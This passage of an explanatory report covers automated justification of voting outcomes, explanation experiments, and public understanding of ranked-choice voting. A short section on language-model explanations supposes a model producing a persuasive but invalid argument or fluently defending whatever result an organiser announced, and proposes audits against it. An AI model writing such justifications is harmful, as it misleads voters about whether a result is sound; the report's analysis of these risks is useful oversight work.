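| Voters | Alternatives | Possible elections | Ignoring who cast which ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
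| 2 | 3 | 48 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 342 | 83 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 131 million |
| 100 | 3 | 3.2 × 10^84 | 1.7 billion |

A large number of participants makes explanations hard to compute, though it doesn't make a Kemeny winner hard to find. Even with three voters and three alternatives, Boixel and Endriss's program took between 5 and 30 minutes to find all the minimal justifications for an outcome.

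*A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, 2021) describes a program that starts from the real election, moves to the hypothetical elections that a principle links to it, and then to those linked to them. It stops when it has enough constraints to force the outcome, so it doesn't have to list them all. It also ignores who cast which ballot. Nardi aimed at about ten voters and three or four alternatives, and reports that the program justifies outcomes in moderately sized problems within minutes. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss published a version under the same title in 2022, with an experiment on 180 elections from real data, each with four alternatives and five to eight voters. That scale is enough for a hiring committee, but Nardi warns that for a large electorate, a justification might be too long to help anyone even if a program could find it.

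Boixel and de Haan, in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions* (2021), proved that deciding whether a justification exists is NEXP-hard if the principles are written in general form ("for every election…"). NEXP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose proposed solutions take exponential time to check. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method that works on every input even if P equals NP.

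The problem is easier if the input lists every application of every principle, though that list can be exponentially long. Even then, the problem is probably harder than any in NP, because the program must find principles that some voting rule satisfies and show that no such rule gives a different outcome. It becomes easy if each listed constraint concerns only one election, as Pareto does. But such principles seldom settle a real vote, and Boixel and de Haan showed that constraints linking just two elections make the problem NP-hard.

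A proposed justification that is only a set of constraints is also hard to check in general, because the checker must show that the constraints together force the outcome. A step-by-step argument avoids this work because readers can check it one line at a time.

### An easy sum with a long explanation

A rule that is easy to compute can still be hard to justify. Suppose two voters rank three alternatives A, B, C and a third ranks them B, C, A. The Borda count ties A and B on four points each, a result that takes seconds to work out by hand. Boixel and Endriss's program could not find a justification for this tie, because the known arguments for it refer to much larger elections with imaginary extra voters, which Boixel and Endriss had excluded as unhelpful to human readers.

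Peters and colleagues allow imaginary voters. Their method builds an artificial election that has an obvious winner and the same majorities as the real one, apart from scale. Applied to the 100 ballots from the earlier example, it justifies B's victory as follows:

1. If 100 people rank A, B, C, another 100 rank B, C, A and another 100 rank C, A, B, all three alternatives should tie by symmetry.
2. If five people rank B, A, C and five rank B, C, A, then B should win.
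3. If 20 people rank A, B, C and 20 rank B, A, C, then A and B should tie.
4. Only B is among the winners in all three groups, so by reinforcement B wins when all 350 people vote together.
5. In that combined election, A leads B by 90, B leads C by 150 and C leads A by 60. These are exactly three times the real margins of 30, 50 and 20, so B should win the real election too.

Proving the last step takes several smaller steps. These use the principles that all alternatives tie if every head-to-head contest is tied, and that copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the winner. A supporter of A might reasonably find the argument less convincing than the totals of 110 and 105.

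Peters and colleagues proved that an argument of this kind for m alternatives needs at most a number of steps proportional to m², and that almost every election needs about that many. This is because the artificial election has to match m(m − 1)/2 margins. The number of voters hardly matters. Their explanation of the Borda result for the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than one for eight voters. A program given the principles that suit the rule can therefore justify a Borda winner that millions of people chose from a short list. With 1,000 alternatives, it would have to match about half a million margins, and the explanation would be too long for anyone to read.

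### Which voters each selected item represents

When a vote selects several items, people may want to know whose views the selection reflects. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) answers this with imaginary money. Each selected item costs one unit, and only people who approve an item can pay for it. Each person's budget, which is what they paid plus what they have left, measures their influence on the result. The supporters of a rejected item can have at most one unit left between them, because otherwise they could have bought it.

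Suppose 100 participants choose ten principles for a chatbot. Sixty of them approve the same seven principles, and the organiser adopts six of these. Ten others approve only one principle, the same one for all ten, and the organiser adopts it too. The remaining 30 get three principles that they all approve. The 60 may complain that their seventh principle lost to one with a sixth of its support. The organiser can use prices to explain why. If each participant has a budget of 0.1 units and each principle has a price of one unit, the 60 have already spent their six units on six principles, and the ten spent their one unit on theirs.

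The same calculation can show that a result is unfair. In the earlier budgeting example, 51 residents supported ten northern projects and 49 supported ten southern ones, and the city funded all ten in the north. The northerners must have paid an average of about 0.196 units each. The southerners paid nothing and can have at most one unit left between them, or about 0.02 each. Northerners therefore had more than nine times as much influence per person as southerners.

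The method needs only the approvals and the final selection, so outsiders can apply it without knowing how the organiser made the choice. They could use it, for example, on a list of principles that a company wrote itself. If everybody can have the same budget, the list meets a recognised standard of proportional representation.

Many sets of payments can fit the same selection, however, so the budgets are one interpretation of the result and do not record how it came about. Boehmer and colleagues show that the simplest interpretation, in which all supporters of an item share its cost equally, does not always reflect people's influence. They propose a polynomial-time method in which people receive money continuously and spend it on selected items they approve. In their experiments, this method could detect that some voters had more influence than others. The approach also assumes that influence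 should be equal, so it will not persuade someone who thinks the items with the most votes should always win.

### Why an alternative could not have won

People whose favourite lost may care more about why it lost than about the winner's merits. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) look for the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees an alternative's defeat, whatever the other results.

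Under Copeland's rule, which counts how many contests each alternative wins, such explanations are short. With 50 alternatives and no ties, each alternative has 49 contests and wins 24.5 of them on average. An alternative that lost 25 contests won at most 24, so some other alternative won more. The organiser can show the losing alternative's supporters those 25 defeats and leave out the other 1,200 contests. If an alternative lost fewer than 25, the explanation must also include some of a stronger rival's wins, but Contet and colleagues proved that 50 results are always enough.

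Averages can also explain a Borda count result. In the example with 100 participants, each alternative takes part in 200 individual comparisons, and C lost 115 of them. An alternative that loses more than half its comparisons has a below-average score and cannot win, so C would have lost no matter how people had ranked A against B.

Contet and colleagues cover six rules and give fast methods for finding the shortest explanations under four of them. They conjecture that fast methods also exist for the other two, Borda and Copeland. They do not cover Kemeny's rule. Their explanations can show C's supporters that C could not win under the Borda count, but not why anyone should prefer the Borda count to another rule.

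### What explanations did in experiments

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of explanation on 180 students in Zurich. The students voted on 24 city projects in a fictional budget. They then saw two possible results, which the researchers had calculated from 200 simulated voters using different methods. One method funded the projects with the most votes, and the other, the Method of Equal Shares, divided the budget equally among voters. The students rated how fair and trustworthy each method was, read an explanation and rated the methods again.

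One group read a description of how each method works, about 100 words long and with a diagram. A second group saw how much of the spending under each method went to projects that individual voters had supported. A third saw how each method divided the money among districts and types of project, next to the voters' preferences. The table shows the average fairness ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

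| Explanation | Most votes, before and after | Equal Shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| How the methods work | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.54, 1.03 |
| Effects on individuals | slightly negative, slightly positive | 0.63, 0.80 |
| Effects on groups | about 0, −0.31 | 0.64, 0.97 |

The description of the procedure raised the rating of Equal Shares the most, even though only 49% of the students who read it said they understood that method "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 87% for the simpler method. The group figures made Equal Shares look fairer and the simpler method look less fair, because they showed that funding the projects with the most votes had matched the voters' preferences less well. An explanation is more useful to people when it can lower their opinion of a result, rather than improving their opinion of any result.

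Trust in Equal Shares also rose, from 0.43 to 0.92 among participants who read how it works, but the researchers changed the wording of the trust scale between the two ratings, which may explain some of the increase. No group rated the methods twice without an explanation in between, so some of the change in the fairness ratings could come from having more time to think. All the participants were students, and none of them lost a real project.

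The Swiss city of Aarau used the findings in its first budget vote in 2023, in which about 1,800 residents took part. Its website explained Equal Shares before the vote and showed the spending by district afterwards. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the usual method would have funded seven.

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022) compared program-generated explanations, based on features of the voting result, with explanations written by crowdworkers and with no explanation. The program's explanations performed as well overall as the crowdworkers'. Compared with both alternatives, they also significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another candidate deserved to win more. Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus report in *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) that explanations often had the greatest effect on participants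 whose least favourite candidate had won.

These are the people an organiser most needs to reach, but a misleading explanation could also score well on the measure by persuading them that nobody else deserved to win. A better test would include explanations of wrong results and measure whether participants notice.

### When two outcomes both have a justification

The five wine tasters' ballots support more than one conclusion. Chianti beats each of the other wines by three votes to two, so anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win alone can justify Chianti in one step. The four principles in the table instead justify a tie between Chianti and Brunello. An organiser could therefore look at the ballots first and then pick principles that lead to the result they want.

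Boixel and Endriss proved that if at least one voting rule satisfies every principle in a set, that set cannot justify two different outcomes for the same ballots. Participants can therefore protect themselves by fixing the principles before anyone votes. A group could also rank its principles in advance and accept whatever outcome the best set justifies. Peters and colleagues suggest that organisers promise certain properties before the vote, then use the explanation to show they kept the promise.

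But fixing the principles can amount to choosing the rule. In 1974, the mathematician H. Peyton Young proved that only the Borda count satisfies four principles: neutrality, reinforcement across electorates of any size, a tie among all alternatives when every contest is tied, and a lone voter getting their favourite. A group that adopts all four has therefore adopted the Borda count, whether or not it realises this. Participants might still find it easier to discuss the four principles than a points system.

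Conflicting justifications may also be uncommon in very small votes. Boixel and Endriss checked all 216 possible elections with three voters and three alternatives, using seven principles. In each election, their program could justify exactly one outcome, which was the Condorcet winner in 204 cases and a three-way tie in the other 12. This happens because one rule satisfies all seven principles in elections of that size. The wine example shows that justifications can conflict in an election with only five voters.

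The condition that some rule must satisfy all the principles matters because a persuasive argument can rest on principles that contradict each other. The following argument for electing A from the 100 ballots is an example. In a group of 75 ballots, 25 for each of the three rankings, the candidates tie by symmetry. Of the 25 ballots that remain, 15 rank A, B, C and 10 rank B, C, A, so A beats both rivals and should win among them. By reinforcement, A should then win the whole election.

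Each step looks reasonable, but no rule can follow all these principles in every election. Suppose we add 18 ballots to the same 25 remaining ones, six for each of the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. The candidates tie on the added ballots by symmetry, so A must still win under reinforcement. But B now beats A by 22 to 21 and C by 31 to 12, so B is the Condorcet winner and should win. Contradictory principles can justify any outcome, so this argument gives no support to A. An organiser can show that a set of principles is consistent by naming one rule that satisfies them all, as the Borda count does for the principles in the wine example.

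Several justifications can also help a group that is still deciding. If one set of principles supports a proposal and another supports its rival, the members can discuss which principles matter more to them. However, trying to satisfy everyone's principles at once can be risky. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) considers a procedure that makes decisions acceptable to as many people as possible, given each person's own principle. If people's principles concern more than the ballots and the result, for example how the rule would have treated other ballots, the procedure becomes vulnerable to what the paper calls "counterfactual deception".

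### Explanations written by language models

A language model could turn a formal justification into ordinary prose and answer questions about it. Boixel and colleagues left translating justifications into natural language to later work. Their online tool displays one step at a time and asks users to rate how easy to understand and how convincing the explanation is. These ratings would not show whether a model had changed the argument while rewording it.

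The danger is greater if the model also has to find the argument. If someone asks it why A should win the 100-person vote, it might produce the faulty argument above, which is shorter and easier to follow than the valid one for B. It could defend whichever result the organiser announced just as fluently.

An organiser can reduce this risk by using the language model only to reword formal steps found by a solver. Another program then checks that each sentence refers to the same ballots, principle and conclusion as the step it rewords. The organiser can also publish the formal steps so that critics can check them with their own software. Auditors could give the model a false result to see whether it still writes a justification.

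These checks cover only the reasoning from the ballots to the outcome, not whether simulated ballots match real people's views. The model might also leave out that the participants, or the company, chose the principles, and that other reasonable principles would have led to another winner. A program that compares sentences with formal steps would miss this omission, so the organiser should state the choice of principles separately, before the argument begins.

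## Public understanding of voting rules and trust in results

Most voters never read a justification or an audit report, but they still have to decide whether to accept the result. Critics of complicated voting rules argue that people cannot trust what they do not understand. Studies of this claim measure three things: whether people can fill in a ballot, whether they know how ballots become a result, and whether they feel that they understand. A voter may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, someone who copies a recommended ranking from a leaflet can fill in the ballot correctly without knowing how officials will count it.

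Much of the evidence concerns instant-runoff voting in the United States, where people usually call it ranked-choice voting. The rule is politically contentious there. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*, 17 states had banned it by September 2025.

### What voters say they understand

After New York City's 2025 primaries, 96% of voters in a poll said their ballot was simple to complete, and 81% said they understood ranked-choice voting very or extremely well. The figures come from *Ranked Choice Voting in New York City's 2025 Primaries* (2025) by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison, because voters might say the same about any ballot.

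For *Self-Reported Understanding of Ranked-Choice Voting* (2019), Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey surveyed 2,189 voters after the November 2014 elections. They compared voters in four Californian cities with ranked-choice local elections to voters in similar cities with plurality elections.

| Voters who said… | Plurality cities | Ranked-choice cities |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were "very easy" to understand | 73% | 61% |
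| The instructions were at least "somewhat easy" | 93% | 88% |
| They understood their city's system "very" or "extremely" well | 63% | 54% |
| They understood it "not at all well" | 14% | 13% |

Voters found the ranked ballot somewhat harder than the plurality ballot, and the difference was largest for older people. White and nonwhite voters in the ranked-choice cities found the instructions about equally easy. In the plurality cities, 80% of white voters and 65% of nonwhite voters called their instructions very easy.

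Voters' reports of their own understanding may say little about what they know. In the last row of the table, one in seven voters in the plurality cities said they did not understand plurality voting at all, although the rule is just that the candidate with the most votes wins. When the same survey asked about "winner-take-all" rules, only 9.8% of all respondents said they did not understand them at all. Some people probably knew the rule but not its name. New America's *The Voting Experience*, a review of the research, gives 9.8% as the figure for plurality, which wrongly suggests that fewer people failed to understand plurality than ranked-choice voting.

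### What voters know about the count

Donovan and colleagues did not test whether people could work out a winner. A better survey might show people the 100 ballots from the earlier example and ask what happens to C's 25 ballots after C is eliminated.

A 2013 survey in Minneapolis gives an indirect measure of how well voters understood instant-runoff voting. Voters who had not ranked several candidates were asked why, and could agree with more than one reason. According to the City of Minneapolis' *2013 Post Election Survey Summary Results*, 12% said they didn't know they could, 35% said they didn't understand that part of the ballot, and 38% agreed that they had wanted to give their favourite an advantage. Under instant-runoff, a second choice counts only after the first choice has lost, so leaving it blank cannot help the favourite. The voters who gave that reason had filled in valid ballots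 but seem to have misunderstood the count.

Voters who rank only one candidate are not necessarily confused. IVN's *The Argument That Ranked Choice Voting Is Too Confusing for Voters* reports a FairVote poll taken after Washington's first ranked-choice election in 2026, in which 56% of voters who ranked only one candidate said they liked only one. In New York, the share of voters who ranked more than one candidate in at least one race fell from 88.3% in 2021 to 79.0% in 2025, while serious ballot errors became rarer.

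A full ranking also doesn't prove that a voter understands the rule. The NYC Campaign Finance Board's *Voter Analysis Report* found the same five names in the same order on 74,185 ballots in the 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, or 14.2% of all ballots that used all five ranks. In 2021, the most common full ranking made up only 0.1% of such ballots. The board sees this as a sign that voters and organisations are using the system more strategically, but a voter can follow an organisation's list without knowing how votes transfer.

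People seem to learn a voting rule better by practicing it than by reading about it. New America describes an experiment in which a short practice session made people significantly more likely to understand how ranked-choice elections work. In another experiment, longer written descriptions did not make the rule seem easier to use.

Even specialists can know a rule without knowing exactly how officials apply it. *Counting by the Book* (2026) compared Alaska's official counts with the results of a program based on the state's election law. The program reproduced the published rounds of all 22 multi-round contests only after researchers changed how it handled ballots that ranked a candidate twice or gave two candidates the same rank.

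### Who loses votes through mistakes

Ballot records show what people did rather than what they say they understood. Pettigrew and Radley (2025), in *Overvotes, Overranks, and Skips*, analysed more than three million ballots. The ballots came from two states, Alaska and Maine, and two cities, New York and San Francisco, and covered more than 150 ranked-choice races. In a typical race, 4.8% of voters made at least one of three mistakes. Parry and Kidd, in *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, set out the breakdown:

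| Mistake | Ballots with it | Share of these that officials rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking one candidate more than once | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Skipping a rank | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Giving two candidates the same rank | 0.6% | 65.8% |

Pettigrew and Radley found that officials were about ten times more likely to reject a vote in a ranked race than in other races, but Parry and Kidd calculate that the rejections amounted to only about 0.47% of ballots. In a city with a million voters, roughly 4,700 people would have their votes rejected in a ranked race, compared with about 470 in an ordinary one. That is a real harm, though it would change the winner only in a very close race.

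Ballot rejections also depend on the rules for handling mistakes. When a voter skips a rank, New York's officials move on to the next valid choice. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) finds that such rules vary from place to place and affect how many ballots count. Parry and Kidd argue that skipped and repeated rankings are not really errors, since a program can process them without guessing what the voter meant. But Pettigrew and Radley think skips usually show that voters have misunderstood the process.

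Mistake rates varied with the demographics of the precinct. In New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, the rate was 3 percentage points higher in precincts where nearly everybody was Black than in precincts with almost no Black voters. The same comparison for Hispanic voters gave a gap of 4.4 points. The rate was 3.3 points lower in precincts where nearly everyone had a degree than in those where almost no one did. These figures describe precincts, so they cannot show which individuals made the mistakes.

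*More Choices, More Problems?* (Cormack, 2023) compared New York's 2021 primary with two earlier mayoral elections that did not use rankings. Districts with lower incomes and less education had more invalid ballots in 2021. Parry and Kidd object that Cormack found no significant overall increase in errors, and that the two earlier elections were one-sided while the 2021 primary had over a dozen candidates. Cormack's follow-up, *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026), found that the share of invalid ballots fell substantially between 2021 and 2025, and that the link with education weakened but persisted. The Campaign Finance Board gives the rate of errors that invalidate a ballot as 1.2% in 2021 and 0.9% in 2025.

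Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different elections. *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error* (Maloy and Ward, 2021) found that ranked ballots led more people to break an instruction but did not increase the number of void votes. Voters may also leave a ballot blank. In an experiment described by New America and based on San Francisco's 2020 local elections, only 45% of poorly informed people chose anyone on a single-choice ballot, compared with 70% on a ranked one.

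An online consultation about an AI system could avoid most of these errors, because the software can reject a ballot with two first choices. Participants could still misunderstand how a ranking affects the result.

### When the first-round leader loses

Suppose C's 25 supporters in the earlier example ranked B second instead of A. A would lead the first round 40 to 35, but B would win the second round 60 to 40. Reformers adopt ranked-choice voting partly so that a broadly acceptable candidate can overtake one with a large minority of support.

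Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come-from-behind victories under ranked-choice voting and runoff*, ran a survey experiment with US voters. Satisfaction fell significantly when the first-round leader lost under ranked-choice voting. It fell less when the leader lost a separate runoff, perhaps because people can watch a majority form when everybody votes again. The respondents were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had nothing at stake in the result.

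Cerrone and McClintock also looked at places where a first-round leader lost in one of the first two ranked-choice elections. The vast majority of these places later repealed the rule or saw a visible attempt to repeal it. In Maine, Republicans came to oppose ranked-choice voting fiercely, especially after a Democrat who trailed in the first round unseated a Republican congressman in 2018. These reactions may have had more to do with who lost than with whether people understood the count.

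Alaska had a similar dispute. Anthony, Manion and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Landscape and Voters' Understanding of RCV in Alaska*, report that Sarah Palin, a Republican who had just lost a ranked-choice election for Congress, was the first to sign a petition to repeal ranked-choice voting. The repeal campaign's founders said the rule confused voters, but also indicated that they wanted to help conservative Republicans win.

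Some people dislike ranked-choice voting but want what it aims to provide, a winner with a majority, which plurality winners often lack. *Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste* reports that in a national sample that tried both ranking candidates and casting a single vote, 78% preferred the single vote, but 49% thought it very or extremely important for the winner to have a majority.

Other studies are more favourable to ranked-choice voting. In Utah, more than 75% of voters found it easy, and over 80% were confident the count was accurate, though about as many preferred plurality as preferred ranked-choice voting. Gutiérrez, Simmons and Transue (2022) argue in *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes* that ranking candidates can increase support for democracy even among people whose favourite loses, and their survey experiment gave this some support.

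### Complicated systems that voters keep

Voters in several countries have used more complicated rules for decades. In Germany and New Zealand, each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, and the party votes largely determine how many seats each party gets. German polls have often found that many people do not know this. *Mixed electoral systems* counts 32 countries whose national parliaments combined local and party-list seats in 2025.

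In 2011, about 58% of New Zealand voters chose to keep mixed-member proportional representation. Irish voters refused in 1959 and 1968 to replace the single transferable vote with plurality, although few people could calculate how a winning candidate's surplus votes transfer. These votes show that a majority can accept a rule without being able to carry it out. But both systems had advantages that a new consultation lacks, such as a record of past results and rival parties with a strong interest in catching errors.

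Familiarity seems to help in the United States too. When San Francisco first used ranked-choice voting in 2004, Black and Latino voters were less likely than others to say they understood it. New America reports that researchers found no racial gap a year later. In *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting*, Barkley tested mock ballots on 923 people and found that those from states where the rule is widely used viewed it more favourably. However, these states may have adopted it because their residents already liked it. Barkley also found that people more hostile to both major parties were more likely to consider the ranked ballot democratic, though such hostility has little to do with knowing how the ballot works.

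Confusion and distrust often occur together. *The impact of voter confusion in ranked choice voting* (Atkeson, McKown-Dawson and colleagues, 2024) reports an exit poll from Santa Fe's first ranked-choice election, in 2018, in which 16% of voters said they had felt very or somewhat confused. Confused voters had less confidence in the count and ranked fewer candidates. But FairVote (2025) lists a poll from the same election in which 94% of voters were satisfied. If both polls are accurate, at least 10% of voters were both confused and satisfied.

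The Santa Fe poll cannot show that confusion caused the distrust, because people who already distrusted election officials may have been more likely to call the ballot confusing. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) found a similar correlation between understanding and trust in a test of an electronic voting system that lets voters deceive vote buyers. The researchers suspect that this feature lowered trust among people who misunderstood it by drawing their attention to a threat they might not otherwise have considered.

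### People who lost a vote run with AI

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for losing voters' willingness to accept a result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on it with 181 US crowdworkers. Each participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. They all then saw a decision that went against their vote.

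The researchers varied whether participants first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and whether they saw an interactive map of other participants. The map placed people according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on a person to read about their experiences and hear recordings of their voice.

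| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No AI interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Among people who had no interview, the map raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it above roughly three quarters of those who did not. It raised their reported understanding of how the group reached the decision by 0.77 standard deviations. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain (p = 0.06). The map did not measurably change which policies people supported.

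The map increased trust much less among people who had given an interview, with an estimated effect of about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The interview made people feel more heard but had no significant effect on most other measures.

The researchers also interviewed 22 participants. Several who had not seen the map asked for a tally. One said they "would have believed it more" with a percentage, and another called the process "rigged". People who had seen the map often valued seeing where others stood. But a tally didn't satisfy everyone. One participant said that majority support was "not a reason" because it did not show whether the policy was good for business. Another wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass".

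Some participants would obey a decision because they generally follow rules. One said they would have to respect it but could still protest and write letters. Another admitted questioning a vote's legitimacy only after losing it. Several compared the process unfavourably with local elections, where officials count votes in public while journalists watch.

The experiment also shows why an organiser should not treat trust as proof of a fair process. The researchers had decided in advance that every participant would lose, so they showed supporters of a proposal a selection of real people who mostly opposed it, and showed opponents the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but stopped doubting after finding their own recording on the map, even though the selection was not representative. A dishonest organiser could use the same design to make a false result more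 convincing.

With about 45 people in each group, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. None of the decisions took effect, so participants had nothing to comply with. The map combined vote totals, life stories and voices, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised trust.

The 22 interviews are useful for finding out what people object to, but not for estimating how many people share an objection. In a random sample of 22, an objection held by 10% of the population would come up at least once about 90% of the time. But if half the sample mentioned an objection, the true share could plausibly be from 28% to 72%. This sample was not random, since participants volunteered for the interviews, and only a few came from the group that had neither the map nor the AI interview.

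### From "people do not understand it" to "it is illegitimate"

Whether a lack of understanding makes a voting rule illegitimate depends on what people fail to understand. If they only feel unsure, that is weak evidence that the rule is illegitimate. In the cities with plurality voting that Donovan and colleagues studied, one in seven voters said they did not understand plurality at all, but hardly anyone would conclude that those elections were illegitimate.

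The inference is stronger if people cannot express their views correctly. They then lose votes through mistakes, and the result is unfair if those mistakes are concentrated among poorer or less educated people. An organiser can often solve this without changing the rule, by improving the form or letting people practise.

Not knowing how the count works matters most when nobody else can check it. An Irish voter who cannot calculate a surplus can rely on candidates' representatives, who watch the count and would complain about an error. When a company consults people about its own chatbot, there may be nobody with opposing interests who has access to the data. Surveys showing that people trust an election cannot by themselves refute the German court's argument that citizens should be able to check it themselves, because that argument does not depend on how much they trust the election.

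A requirement that AI systems use simple rules would need evidence that simplicity itself increases trust. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a simple or a complicated rule for a real decision that affects them. Both rules would give the same result in the cases chosen, so the outcome could not explain a difference in trust. Everyone would get the same practice, and some people in each group would receive an independent auditor's report.

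The researchers should then test what people know as well as ask how they feel. They could announce a wrong result in a practice vote and see who notices. They could also measure acceptance separately among winners and losers. To detect a rise in acceptance from 60% to 65%, they would need about 1,500 people for each rule, and more to study losers alone. They would also have to repeat the vote several times, because a new rule may seem worse until people get used to it.

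If practice or an independent audit removed the simple rule's advantage, organisers could keep the complicated rule and provide the practice or audit. The case for requiring a simple rule would be much stronger if, even with these measures, people missed wrong results under the complicated rule but caught them under the simple one. Organisers would still have to weigh this benefit against any loss of fairness, such as a slight majority taking a whole city's budget.
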